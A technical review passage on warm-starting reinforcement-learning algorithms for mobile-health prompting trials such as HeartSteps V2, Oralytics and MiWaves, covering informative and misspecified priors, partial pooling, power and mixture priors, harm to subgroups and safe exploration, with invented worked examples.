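The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an earlier trial suggests an effect of 0.25 with a prior standard deviation of 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5. The app makes five decisions a day and ignores delayed effects. On the first day, the probability that a prompt helps is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.5 exceeds zero, about 0.69, so the app sends a prompt with that probability. With a prior mean of zero, it would send one with probability 0.50.

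The prior contains $1/0.5^2=4$ units of information. If the app sends prompts half the time, each decision adds $0.25/2.5^2=0.04$ units, so the new data match the prior's weight after 100 decisions, or 20 days. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the prior contains 100 units, and matching it takes 2,500 decisions, or 500 days, far longer than V2's 90 days.

Suppose the person's first week goes badly and her own 35 decisions give an estimated effect of −0.5. That estimate has a standard error of about 0.85, so it could easily be noise. The table shows how it would update different priors.

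| Prior mean and standard deviation | First-day probability | Probability after the bad week | Decisions needed to match the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, nearly flat | 0.50 | 0.28 | Almost none |
| 0 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 100 |
| 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 100 |
| 0.25 and 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2,500 |

One noisy week can cut her prompts almost in half under the nearly flat prior but hardly changes them under the narrow one, where only V2's upper limit of 0.8 would restrain sending. Narrowing the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1 also raises the first-day probability from 0.69 to 0.99, even though the mean effect stays the same. With this formula, a team that wants a firm prior but a moderate start would have to lower the mean or clip the probability.

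The 20-day estimate also assumes that the app can act at every decision time. *IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020) reports that ten participants in V2 were available at only about 23% of decision times, because they were already active, had just received another notification or had lost their connection. At that rate, 100 usable decisions take 87 days, so a prior that seems modest can outweigh a participant's own data for nearly the whole trial. The period is even longer if the app rarely sends prompts. At a sending probability of 0.1, the data need 278 usable decisions to match the same prior.

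### The delayed effect taken from V1

V2's algorithm requires a suggestion's immediate benefit to exceed an estimate of its later cost. At a recent dose of messages $x$, the probability of sending, before clipping, is

$$\Pr\big(f(s)^\top\beta>\eta(x)\big),\qquad \eta(x)=\gamma\,\big[H(x,0)-H(x,1)\big].$$

$H(x,a)$ is the expected sum of discounted future rewards after action $a$. If $\eta$ were 0.1 in the invented example, the first-day probability would fall from 0.69 to 0.62.

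To calculate $H$, Liao and colleagues used a simplified Markov decision process in which a suggestion affects the future only by raising the dose. Weather, location and availability vary independently of what the app does. For the first day, they took the frequency of each context, the chance of being available and the reward model from V1, and solved for the best policy based on dose. This gave a starting version, $H_1$. Each night, the algorithm repeats the calculation with the participant's own data to get $H^*$, then combines the two:

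$$H=(1-w)H_1+wH^*.$$

The weight $w$ stays the same throughout the trial. If it is 0.5, the V1 estimate still supplies half of $H$ on day 90, whereas an ordinary prior would have less influence by then. The designers chose $w$ by simulation. When they tested this procedure on three subsets of the V1 participants, it produced weights of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.1, so 37 people were too few to determine how much weight the V1 estimate should get.

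### Oralytics

The Oralytics team used three earlier datasets for different purposes (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). ROBAS 3 followed 31 people for 90 days with a toothbrush that recorded pressure as well as duration, so the team built its simulator from those data. The team used ROBAS 2, which recorded only duration, to help set the parameters of a penalty subtracted from the reward to represent the burden of messages. Neither study sent any messages.

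The team based the prior on a pilot of Oralytics with nine people over 35 days, which was the only evidence on messages. They considered the same data too sparse to build a second simulator for a 70-day trial. Weak data is easier to defend in a prior, because the trial's own results can correct the prior but not a simulator that the team used to design the algorithm.

Trella and colleagues fitted a model with 15 coefficients to at most 70 decision points for each of the nine pilot participants. They treated a coefficient as important if its average standardized size across participants exceeded 0.15, and did not test for statistical significance. For important coefficients, they set the prior mean to the average estimate and the prior standard deviation to the standard deviation across participants. For the others, they set the prior mean to zero and halved the standard deviation, a reduction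 they call "an arbitrary choice".

The team made an exception for the coefficient for the overall effect of a message, which passed the threshold but was negative. They reasoned that a message should either improve the next brushing session or leave it unchanged, so they classed this coefficient as unimportant and set its mean to zero. In the resulting prior, the only message coefficient with a nonzero mean is the one for opening the app the day before, which raises the expected effect of a message by 53 points, with a standard deviation of 56. A point is one second of brushing without excessive pressure, and the average session in ROBAS 3 scored about 63.

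This coefficient affects the first decisions. On a morning when a person's recent brushing and recent number of messages are both in the middle of their possible ranges, the prior probability that a message helps is 50% if she did not open the app the day before and about 82% if she did. The pilot models estimated the negative overall effect and the 53-point increase together. By replacing the negative effect with zero and keeping the increase, the team made the prior more favorable than the pilot estimates to sending messages to people who had opened the app the day before.

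The team chose the spread more cautiously. In the main trial, the algorithm learned a single set of coefficients for all participants, so the unknown quantity was an average across people. The standard error of an average over nine people is one-third of the standard deviation between them. The team used the full standard deviation, which gave the pilot estimate one-ninth of the weight it would have had as a direct measurement of the new trial's average. The whole pilot therefore counts about as much as one participant. That seems reasonable because the pilot had only nine people, and its algorithm pooled their data, so their results were not independent.

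The prior is inexact in two ways. First, the team fitted the models to brushing scores, but the algorithm learns from a reward that also subtracts a penalty for messages. Second, the team set the noise variance to 3,878, the average residual variance in the nine personal models. Each model has 15 coefficients fitted to 70 observations, so it fits some of the noise, which would make that figure about a fifth too low unless the team corrected for it.

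### MiWaves

MiWaves sends messages to adults aged 18 to 25 to help them reduce their cannabis use. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the version used in a trial of 122 people. The algorithm made two decisions a day for 30 days. Its reward measures engagement from 0, for not using the app, to 3, for completing a check-in and reporting that they had thought about or used a suggestion.

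The prior came from SARA, a study of an app that asked a similar age group to complete surveys about substance use. Each day, SARA sent participants an inspirational message with probability 0.5. The team removed people with too many missing reports of cannabis use, which left 42 of the 70 participants. SARA had no question about using suggestions, so its data could not be used to distinguish a reward of 2 from a reward of 3. The team randomly assigned half of the completed surveys to each reward, so the prior contains no real information about that distinction.

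MiWaves describes a participant's situation with three yes-or-no variables: recent engagement, time of day and recent cannabis use. With all their combinations, the reward model has eight baseline coefficients and eight for the effect of a message. Ghosh and colleagues set the prior using the V2 method. Only two coefficients were significant in the SARA data, both in the baseline, so all eight message effects got a prior mean of zero.

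SARA made decisions only once a day, so it had no data on time of day. As with app use in V2, the team gave this variable's coefficient a prior mean of zero and the average spread of comparable coefficients. They then reduced the spread for combinations of variables, dividing it by four for pairs and by eight for all three together, with a minimum of 0.1. They expected these combinations to matter little and wanted strong evidence before the algorithm acted on them.

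The prior set every expected message effect to zero, so SARA had almost no influence on the direction of the first decisions. MiWaves converts beliefs about the effect into sending probabilities with a smooth curve that rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and gives 0.3 for an effect of exactly zero. The curve helps policies settle on similar values if someone repeats the trial, a property that Zhang and colleagues linked to replicable analysis. Averaging the curve over the prior gives a first-day sending probability of about 0.45, which a new participant would hardly notice as different from a random start. The prior is more useful later, because its limited spread keeps a few noisy results from causing large swings in the sending probability.

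| Quantity | HeartSteps V2 | Oralytics | MiWaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the prior | V1, 37 people | Pilot, 9 people | SARA, 42 people |
| Coefficients with nonzero means | Significant in the group regression | Average standardized size above 0.15, with one exception | Significant in the group regression |
| Variable missing from the earlier data | App use | None | Time of day |
| Noise variance | From V1, fixed | From the pilot | From SARA, then updated weekly |
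| Data behind the simulator | V1 | ROBAS 3, plus the pilot's rate of app opening | SARA |
| Learning across participants | None | One model for everyone | Partial pooling |

### Partial pooling

An algorithm can also learn from the other people in the current trial. V2's separate learning makes no use of them. Oralytics' full pooling uses all their data but assumes that everyone in the same recorded situation responds in the same way. Partial pooling is a compromise that Tomkins and colleagues introduced to this field with an algorithm called IntelligentPooling. It divides each person's coefficients into two parts:

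$$w_i=w_{\text{pop}}+u_i.$$

The first part is the population average. The second is person $i$'s deviation from it, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_u$. An earlier trial can supply the prior for $w_{\text{pop}}$, which everyone's data then update.

Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *reBandit*, the paper that introduced the MiWaves algorithm, derive how such a model combines the two sources. For a single effect, their result is a weighted average:

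$$\hat w_i=\kappa_i\,b_i+(1-\kappa_i)\,\hat w_{\text{pop}},\qquad \kappa_i=\frac{I_i}{I_i+1/\sigma_u^2}.$$

As before, $b_i$ is the estimate from her own data and $I_i$ is the information in those data. If people hardly differ, $\sigma_u$ is small and the population average gets nearly all the weight, as in full pooling. Her own data get most of the weight when people differ greatly, as in separate learning.

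The prior standard deviation of 0.5 in the invented example could combine 0.3 for uncertainty about the population average with 0.4 for differences between people, because $0.3^2+0.4^2=0.5^2$. The estimate from her own data would then get 18% of the weight after one week and 74% after 90 days with every decision time available, and the population estimate would get the rest.

Partial pooling also reduces the influence of people who stay longest. In a fully pooled algorithm, someone who provides 450 decisions counts about eight times as much as someone who leaves after 55. With partial pooling, the person who stays longer in this example would count about three times as much towards the population average, because even a perfect measurement of one person provides limited information about everyone else. Some bias remains if people leave because prompts don't suit them.

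Designers rarely know $\sigma_u$ in advance, so both algorithms estimate it during the trial using empirical Bayes, which chooses the variances that make the observed rewards most probable. If participants' results differ more than noise can explain, the estimate of $\sigma_u$ rises and the algorithm personalizes more. With few participants, the estimate is unreliable, so the starting value matters.

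MiWaves started with $\sigma_u=0.1$ for every coefficient and a noise variance of 0.85. If messages were sent half the time, the estimate of a message's overall effect from a person's own data would get 15% of the weight after all 60 decisions. If the trial data raised $\sigma_u$ to 0.3, that weight would be 61%. MiWaves therefore started close to full pooling and could personalize substantially only if the participants turned out to differ.

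Tomkins and colleagues tried IntelligentPooling with ten new participants in V2. The algorithm used a prior from V1, data from the trial's first ten participants and the new participants' own results. When the first new participant joined, the earlier ten had supplied only 107 usable data points. Because there were so few people, the team let only two coefficients vary between individuals: the baseline level of activity and the overall effect of a suggestion.

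Afterwards, they applied three learning methods to the same records. The estimates barely moved from the prior with separate learning, but moved further with partial or full pooling. Partial pooling also gave different effect estimates for different people, with less uncertainty than separate learning. The faster movement suggests that pooling can help where one person's data are scarce, but the true effects are unknown, so the comparison can't show that the estimates moved in the right direction. The paper's mathematical guarantee doesn't establish that pooling helps either, because its upper limit on regret grows in proportion to the number of users for a fixed total number of decisions.

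reBandit uses the same division into population and personal parts on a larger scale. It allows 24 coefficients per person to vary, because it estimates the eight message effects twice, as V2 does. Ghosh and colleagues wrote a new procedure for updating the variances because, they argue, IntelligentPooling can't run stably without supervision. Their stated evidence is that they could not run its published code, while Tomkins and colleagues report stable operation in their pilot. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether another team can reuse the software. reBandit also subtracts a penalty from the reward for each message, scaled to how much the person's rewards vary, to account for delayed effects without a model like V2's.

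### Early and late enrollment

Pooling helps people who enroll late more than those who enroll first, because they can benefit from the data of everyone who joined before them, while the first participant has only the earlier trial to draw on. The next table continues the invented example and assumes that earlier participants completed all 450 decisions and received prompts half the time. The last column gives the newcomer's typical first-day probability if prompts have no average effect in the new population.

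| Earlier participants | Uncertainty about the average effect | Newcomer's uncertainty about her own effect | Her first-day probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Ten earlier participants remove most of the old trial's influence on the newcomer's first day. But the uncertainty about how prompts affect her can't fall below 0.40, however many people came before her, because their data don't show how she differs from the average. The algorithm can estimate that difference only after she receives some prompts.

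Late enrollment helps even more if responses change over time. Tomkins and colleagues extended their model with a term for how long a person has been in the study, so that people in their tenth week can benefit from what the algorithm learned about others at that stage. They simulated a population in which prompts became harmful from the seventh week. In their tenth week, members of the last group to enroll received prompts at 6% of decision times, compared with 30% for the first group, for whom the algorithm had no data from people further into the study.

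Tomkins and colleagues list this inequality as a limitation of their method and suggest that other models might treat successive groups more equally. A good prior from an earlier trial narrows the gap, since it helps most when the current trial has little data, but the enrollment schedule can widen it. Oralytics chose messages using only the pilot-based prior until the first weekly update after its 15th participant had started, which the team expected to take about five weeks. During this period, the algorithm updated its estimates but did not use them to choose messages. The team wanted the period to warm-start the algorithm and make later analysis easier. On that schedule, the first person to enroll would spend half of her 70 days with a policy based only on data from nine pilot participants, while someone who joined in the sixth week would benefit from the new trial's data from her first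 day.

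## When the earlier trial misleads

In the last section's invented trial, every new participant started with an expected prompt effect of 0.25. Suppose each prompt actually lowers one participant's reward by 0.25, so the best policy is never to prompt her. How soon the algorithm learns this depends mostly on the prior's standard deviation.

For now, we assume that the app sends prompts at half of the decision times. Her true effect is as far below zero as the prior mean is above it, so the expected estimate reaches zero when her own data carry as much weight as the prior. As in the last section, that takes 100 decisions if the prior's standard deviation is 0.5 and 2,500 if it is 0.1. A 90-day trial has only 450 decisions, so under the narrower prior the expected estimate is still 0.17 when the trial ends.

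For the wider prior, the assumption about how often the app sends prompts is nearly right, because the sending probability falls from 0.69 to about 0.5 as the estimate falls to zero. With the narrow prior, the probability starts at 0.99, and an app that almost always sends a prompt collects almost no data on what happens without one. If the probability stayed at 0.99, it would take about 63,000 decisions, or 35 years, for the estimate to reach zero. Clipping the probability at 0.8, HeartSteps V2's upper limit, reduces this to about 3,900 decisions, still far more than the trial includes.

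The next table gives rough totals for this participant over 450 decisions, with probabilities clipped between 0.1 and 0.8. Each prompt she receives lowers her reward by 0.25.

| Start | Prompts in 90 days |
|---|---|
| Prior mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 160 |
| Prior mean 0.25, standard deviation 0.5 | 200 |
| Random at 0.5 throughout | 225 |
| Prior mean 0.25, standard deviation 0.1 | 360 |

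Starting from the wrong mean adds about 40 prompts for her, and false confidence in that mean adds another 160. The wider prior is consistent with the population, since it implies that about one person in six has an effect of −0.25 or lower. Under the narrow prior, the chance of an effect that low is less than one in three million.

### Thompson sampling with the wrong prior

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a limit on what a wrong prior can cost on average. In their setup, each person's average rewards come from a true prior $P$, but the algorithm uses another prior, $P'$. Over $H$ decisions, its expected total reward differs from that of Thompson sampling with the right prior by at most

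$$2H^2\cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,P')\cdot B.$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the two priors' probabilities for the same event. $B$ is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions. The result assumes that the algorithm's model is otherwise correct, including the noise, and that a person's average rewards stay the same throughout.

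The proof compares two copies of the algorithm, one with each prior. Given the same history, the probability that they choose differently is at most the distance between their posteriors. Averaged over histories, that distance is at most twice the distance between the priors. Over $H$ decisions, the chance that the copies diverge is therefore at most $2H\cdot\mathrm{TV}$. Once they diverge, they collect different data, and the loss can be as large as $B$ at each of the $H$ decisions. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a case in which the loss grows this fast, but that case has many more actions than decisions.

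For a prompting trial, the limit is too loose to be much use. No algorithm can lose more than $HB$ in total, so the limit is informative only if the distance is below $1/(2H)$, which is 1/900 for 450 decisions. Two normal priors with a standard deviation of 0.5 are that close only if their means differ by less than about 0.0014. Over just the first ten decisions, the limit is informative for means that differ by up to 0.06. The limit also applies only to the average over everyone drawn from $P$, so it does not rule out large losses for the participant above.

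Their simulations show why the spread of the prior matters as well as its mean. With six actions and ten decisions per person, one version of the algorithm learned only the mean from earlier people and assumed the spread. Its performance leveled off well below a version that learned both. The version that learned both performed nearly as well as one that used the true prior, but it had first used 5,000 simulated people for exploration.

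### Why old data can't always help

Cheung and Lyu (2024) prove in *Leveraging (Biased) Information* that, without some limit on how far the old and new averages differ, no algorithm can always benefit from old data when they are accurate and ignore them when they aren't. They compare algorithms with UCB, a standard algorithm that chooses the action with the highest plausible reward and here learns only from new data.

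The proof uses two possible worlds with identical old data. In a prompting trial, the old data might indicate that prompts are slightly worse than no prompts. For new participants, this is still true in the first world, but in the second, prompts are slightly better. To beat UCB in the first world, an algorithm must send very few prompts, but it can only tell the worlds apart by sending them. If it sends 25 prompts and the worlds differ by 0.2 standard deviations of the reward, that difference is only one standard error of its estimate, which could easily be chance. The algorithm therefore behaves much the same in both worlds and does worse than UCB in the second. Even an infinite amount of old data doesn't help, because the old data are the same in both worlds.

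The way out is to supply a limit $V$ on the difference between the old and new average rewards of each action. Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB, calculates two upper limits on each action's reward. One uses only new data, and the other combines old and new data and adds a margin for bias. The algorithm uses the lower of the two. For an action that is worse than the best one by $\Delta$, $N$ old observations then save roughly as much exploration as

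$$N\cdot\max\left(1-\frac{\omega}{\Delta},\,0\right)^2,\qquad \omega=V+(\text{old average}-\text{new average})$$

new observations would. Suppose that prompts are worse than silence by 0.25, that the old data contain 1,000 prompts and that nothing has actually changed. If the team can guarantee that any bias is at most 0.1, the old data are worth 360 new observations. At 0.2 they are worth 40, and at 0.25 or more they are worth nothing. The limit must be smaller than the effect itself, which is a lot to know about a new population.

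The direction of the bias also matters, because old data that make a bad action look worse than it is help the algorithm drop it sooner. For the participant in the example, the old data make prompts look better than they are by 0.5, so a valid $V$ is at least 0.5 and $\omega$ is at least 1, which is four times the gap. MIN-UCB would therefore ignore the old data on prompts and learn about prompts from scratch.

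These guarantees describe how regret grows over very long periods. Prompts lower this participant's reward by a tenth of the noise standard deviation, and with a gap that small, the proof allows MIN-UCB to send about 85,000 prompts before it has to stop sending them. MIN-UCB also doesn't randomize its actions, so a health trial that used it would lack the known randomization probabilities that later analyses need.

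*Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to an algorithm that randomizes. For each action, the algorithm draws one value from a posterior based on the new data and one from a posterior that also includes the old data. It then takes the median of three values, which are these two draws and the average of the new results. If the values for prompts are 0.1, 0.4 and −0.2, the median is 0.1, and raising the draw that includes the old data above 0.4 would not change it. When the old data are accurate, that draw tends to fall near the new average and steadies the choice. The guaranteed regret grows no faster than that of ordinary Thompson sampling, but this method, too, needs a known limit on the bias.

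### Letting new results set the weight

In *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits*, Chicheng Zhang and colleagues studied warm starts when the degree of mismatch between the old data and the new setting is unknown. Their example of a harmful warm start has two actions. In the old data, the second action has a loss of 0.55 and the first 0.50, but in the new setting the second action's loss is only 0.45. Leaving out constants, about 1,000 old examples can stop UCB from trying the second action for some 22,000 decisions.

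The ARRoW-CB algorithm tries several relative weights for the old and new data at once, ranging from only old data to only new. It trains successive policies with each weight and uses the new results to estimate how well those policies would have done. It then follows the current policy for the weight with the highest estimate so far, except for a small share of decisions made at random. In experiments on hundreds of datasets, a version with eight weights did best overall, ahead of methods that used only one data source and of a version that could choose only between the two.

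This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because ARRoW-CB has a weaker guarantee. As Cheung and Lyu point out, its regret bound grows at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$, while UCB's grows with the logarithm of $T$ for a fixed gap between actions. The experiments also started from examples that gave the result of every action, while a trial record gives the result of only one.

One participant's data are also too noisy for a team to choose a weight from them. After 450 decisions with prompts half the time, the estimated difference between always and never prompting has a standard error of about 0.09 standard deviations of the reward. A typical prompt effect is about that size, so the weight that looks best would often look best by luck. A team could use everyone's results to choose the weight, but the first participants would benefit little.

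*Data-Pooling Reinforcement Learning for Preventative Healthcare Intervention*, the journal version of the hospital study by Chen and colleagues, bases the weight on expected regret instead of estimation error. A large estimation error doesn't always cause regret. If old data overstate a prompt's benefit by half, the estimate is poor, but it still leads to the right decision as long as the true benefit is positive.

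### Different kinds of mismatch

Recent theoretical work has shifted focus from the size of the mismatch between old data and the new setting to where that mismatch occurs. However, *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) notes that much of the research on warm-started bandits still assumes the old data are unbiased.

*Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single limit on the total mismatch is too crude when several variables determine the reward. For example, the effect of location might carry over to a new trial while the effect of recent messages does not. The same total mismatch can change which action is best or leave it the same, so even an algorithm that is given the exact old coefficients may have to explore about as much as one that starts from scratch.

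Han and colleagues' method gives each combination of variables its own allowance for bias and uses the old data only where they narrow the uncertainty. If the team sets an allowance too low, the guarantee for the old data no longer holds. Han and colleagues also offer a version that estimates the allowances during use, but note that the new results can't determine them without further assumptions.

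Poor coverage makes a mismatch between trials more harmful. Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, measure coverage by the combination of variables on which the old data are least informative. The mismatch their algorithm can tolerate shrinks in proportion to this coverage. If evening prompts are half as well covered, the difference between trials must also be about half as large for the old data to remain useful. The algorithm makes one estimate from new data alone and another from both sources, then uses the more reliable one. By contrast, an earlier method for combining the two sources can do worse than learning from new data alone when coverage is poor, as *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) points out.

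When actions also change later states, similarity between the trials doesn't guarantee that the earlier data will help. *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that data from a setting with slightly different transitions can't, in general, reduce the number of new observations needed. Its algorithm avoids this problem by assuming that any change in the transitions is at least a certain size, which makes changes detectable. That assumption is more plausible for a replaced sensor than for a gradual shift in people's habits.

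### Wider priors and power priors

The simplest remedy is a wider prior. Doubling the standard deviation in the example from 0.5 to 1 cuts the prior's weight to a quarter, so the expected estimate for the participant whose prior is wrong reaches zero after 25 decisions instead of 100. But a wider prior is worse for participants for whom the earlier trial's estimate was correct. Their first-day sending probability drops from 0.69 to 0.60, and noise changes it more. After the bad week in the last section's example, it would be 0.39 instead of 0.55.

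A power prior applies the discount directly to the old data. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, which uses one cancer trial to inform the analysis of another, defines it as

$$\pi(\theta\mid D_0,a_0)\propto L(\theta\mid D_0)^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\theta).$$

Here $L(\theta\mid D_0)$ is the probability of the old data $D_0$ if the coefficients are $\theta$, and $\pi_0$ is the prior before seeing those data. The power $a_0$ ranges from 0, which discards the old records, to 1, which counts each one fully, so $N_0$ old records count as about $a_0N_0$ new ones. *The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* gives two reasons for discounting old data. A large old dataset can overwhelm a small new one, and the two samples may differ.

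Zhu and Liao gave all 1,680 old records together the same weight as one new record, which corresponds to a power of 1/1,680. With a discount factor of zero, their critic gives the same estimate as a regression with that power prior and a flat $\pi_0$, apart from the small stabilizing term. The next table applies different powers to 1,680 old records with an average effect of 0.25, using the noise level from the example and assuming prompts half the time.

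| Power $a_0$ | Equivalent new decisions | Prior standard deviation | First-day probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,680 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 420 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| 0.06 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1/1,680 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.52 |

The second column also gives the number of decisions after which the misled participant's expected estimate reaches zero. Zhu and Liao's weight protects her almost completely, but a Thompson sampling prior with that weight would differ little from a random start. Their own method computes a single estimate, not a posterior, and takes its first action from the old policy. If the old trial had ten times as many records, a power prior with a fixed $a_0$ would give it ten times the weight, while Zhu and Liao's rule would still count all the records as one.

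Choosing the power is difficult. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* describes either fixing it in advance and checking how the results change with other values, or giving it its own prior and estimating it. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) derives the best value for predicting new data, which equals 1 when the old data are fully compatible. For a new participant, though, even data from an identical population need discounting, because she may differ from the population average.

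A single power also discounts every estimate equally, including baseline estimates that may carry over well. V2's designers avoided this by setting a separate standard deviation for each coefficient.

### Mixture priors

A mixture prior combines an informative prior with a vague one. In medical statistics, a common version is the robust meta-analytic-predictive prior, whose informative part summarizes earlier trials. If $\epsilon$ is the starting weight of the vague part, its weight after the new data is

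$$\epsilon^*=\frac{\epsilon f_V}{\epsilon f_V+(1-\epsilon)f_I},$$

where $f_V$ and $f_I$ are the probabilities that the vague and informative parts gave to those data. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses this formula to show that the old data lose their influence when they conflict severely with the new. A wider prior has less weight for everyone, while a mixture keeps most of the old information until there is evidence against it.

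That evidence accumulates slowly for one person. Suppose a team gives 80% weight to the narrow prior from the example and 20% to a vague prior centered on zero. The first-day probability is 0.90 before clipping, so the mixture keeps most of the warm start. The table shows the result for the misled participant after 90 days, assuming that she received prompts half the time and that her own data give an estimate of exactly −0.25.

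| Standard deviation of the vague part | Its weight after 90 days | Sending probability before clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 29% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.94 |

The narrow prior alone would give 0.97, and the single prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 would give 0.23. The mixture is therefore a poor substitute for a realistic estimate of how much people differ. Widening its vague component makes it worse, because a distribution spread over a huge range gives little probability to any particular result. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) identifies this as Lindley's paradox, and *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) warns that a very large variance can preserve the old data's influence even when the old and new data conflict strongly.

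Mixtures are much better at detecting a shift in the whole population. Suppose the same two parts describe the average effect across participants, the vague part has a standard deviation of 0.5, and effects differ between people with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the first ten participants complete the trial with an average effect of −0.25, the vague part's weight rises from 20% to about 80%. After 100 participants with the same average, it exceeds 99.9%.

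The starting weight can also come from the data. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes a method that adds just enough of the vague part that a statistical test no longer detects a conflict. But in the first days of a prompting trial, the test has too little data to detect a conflict, so the method would leave the old prior almost unchanged when a participant most needs protection from it.

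### People unlike the average participant

An earlier trial's estimate can be accurate on average but wrong for an entire group. Suppose that prompts add 0.35 to the reward for people with regular hours, who make up 80% of participants, and subtract 0.15 for shift workers. The average effect is 0.25, as in the example, and a new trial with the same mix would confirm it. If the algorithm doesn't record working hours, every shift worker starts with a sending probability of 0.69, and the expected value of the algorithm's estimate for her takes 167 decisions to fall to zero.

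Pooling data from the new trial makes this worse. Once 100 others have completed the trial, the algorithm is more certain of the average, and a new shift worker starts at 0.73. Her estimate takes about 260 decisions to reach zero, or 52 days instead of 33. The others' data are accurate, but most come from people who respond differently from her. The overall results could still look good because the majority's gains outweigh her losses.

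Recording working hours and letting the effect depend on them may not solve the problem, because a small trial may not reveal the difference. Among 37 participants, about seven would be shift workers. If each contributed 210 decisions, the standard error of their average effect would be about 0.18, larger than the effect. A test for a difference between the groups would miss it about one time in three. When it did, V2's method would set the expected difference to zero and halve its standard deviation, so the algorithm would need strong evidence to treat shift workers differently.

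A team can set the prior for such a group separately. *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) does this for a region whose patients may respond differently from those in external data. Its mixture weight is the prior probability that the effects in the region and the external data are related, and its vague part is centered on no effect. For shift workers, a similar prior would lower the first-day probability and let the group's own results count sooner. It would also delay the benefit if the group responds like everyone else.

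An algorithm can also learn which participants resemble each other. *RoME* (Huch, Golbus and colleagues, 2023) lets the effect of a message vary by person and over time, and uses a penalty that pulls the estimates for connected users together. Its estimates for a shift worker could then draw mostly on data from other shift workers, provided that the connections reflect how people respond to prompts. Connections based only on similar age or step counts may not reflect this.

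If the earlier trial missed some groups, recruiting more people from them can provide information that no prior can. *SDF-Bayes* (2021), a method for dose-finding trials, simulates a case in which an earlier trial covered only one of two patient groups. It adjusts how many patients it recruits from each group according to the amount of earlier information. A prompting trial could adjust its recruitment similarly. The first people recruited from the missed groups would still start with the least reliable prior, so the team would have to make that prior wide and accept that these people's early prompts will be close to random.

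## What safe-exploration research says about starting from prior knowledge

A wider prior shortens the time an old trial can mislead an algorithm, but it doesn't restrict what the algorithm may try in the meantime. Research on safe exploration studies such restrictions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divides the methods into two branches. Some methods change the goal of learning, for example by maximizing the worst possible return or by setting a limit on some other quantity. Others keep the usual goal and change how the algorithm explores, either by measuring the risk of each action or by drawing on outside knowledge.

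Warm starts count as outside knowledge, which can enter as initial knowledge, demonstrations, or teacher advice. Initial knowledge, such as HeartSteps V2's prior, sets the algorithm's starting estimates, and the algorithm then explores as usual. Demonstrations are records of someone performing the task, which the algorithm uses to learn a policy before deployment. With teacher advice, a person or a simple controller supplies actions during learning, either on request or whenever the teacher sees a need.

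García and Fernández warn that initial knowledge reduces random exploration but "is not sufficient to prevent the undesirable situations" that arise later. The earlier data may lack information about important situations, and further exploration can lead to new ones in which the algorithm has no basis for choosing an action. It is also not always possible to acquire the initial knowledge safely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the warning for current methods, stating that offline-to-online learning "is not a loophole around safety" because a policy that collects new data must meet the same safety requirements as any other online system.

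One of the survey's success stories supports this caution. The winners of a 2009 competition to control a simulated helicopter started from several error-free teacher policies and used an algorithm that allowed only slight changes to them. Both the starting policies and the limit on changes helped to avoid crashes.

An algorithm that can take advice from a teacher needs a rule for when to ask. García and Fernández's own method calls on the teacher when the current situation is too far from any the algorithm has already handled. A fixed distance threshold could bring in the teacher too late, so a later version makes the algorithm gradually more likely to follow the teacher as the distance grows. In a prompting app, an expert rule could likewise become more likely to take over the further the temperature falls below that of the coldest day in the earlier trial.

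### Four meanings of safety

"Safe" can mean at least four things for an app that sends prompts, and a warm start alone can provide only the weakest.

| Meaning | Example | Can a warm start provide it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher average early reward | More steps in the first week than with a random start | Yes, if the earlier data suit the new participants |
| No worse than a baseline | At least 90% of the steps the old policy would produce | Only while the app follows the old policy and conditions stay the same |
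| Low probability of harm | At most a 1% chance that prompts cause a fall | No, the team needs evidence about the harm itself |
| Never a forbidden action | No prompts while driving | No, the app must remove the option |

Showing that harm is unlikely takes a lot of data. If nobody fell in a trial the size of HeartSteps V1, which had 37 people, the team could rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 8% per person. Ruling out a risk above 1% would take about 300 people without a fall.

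Probability clipping conflicts with the last meaning in the table. If an app keeps every action's probability at 0.1 or higher, it has at least a 90% chance of taking any particular action at least once within 22 decisions, no matter how strongly the prior favors other actions. The app therefore has to make dangerous prompts unavailable, as V1 did when the phone detected driving.

### Conservative bandits

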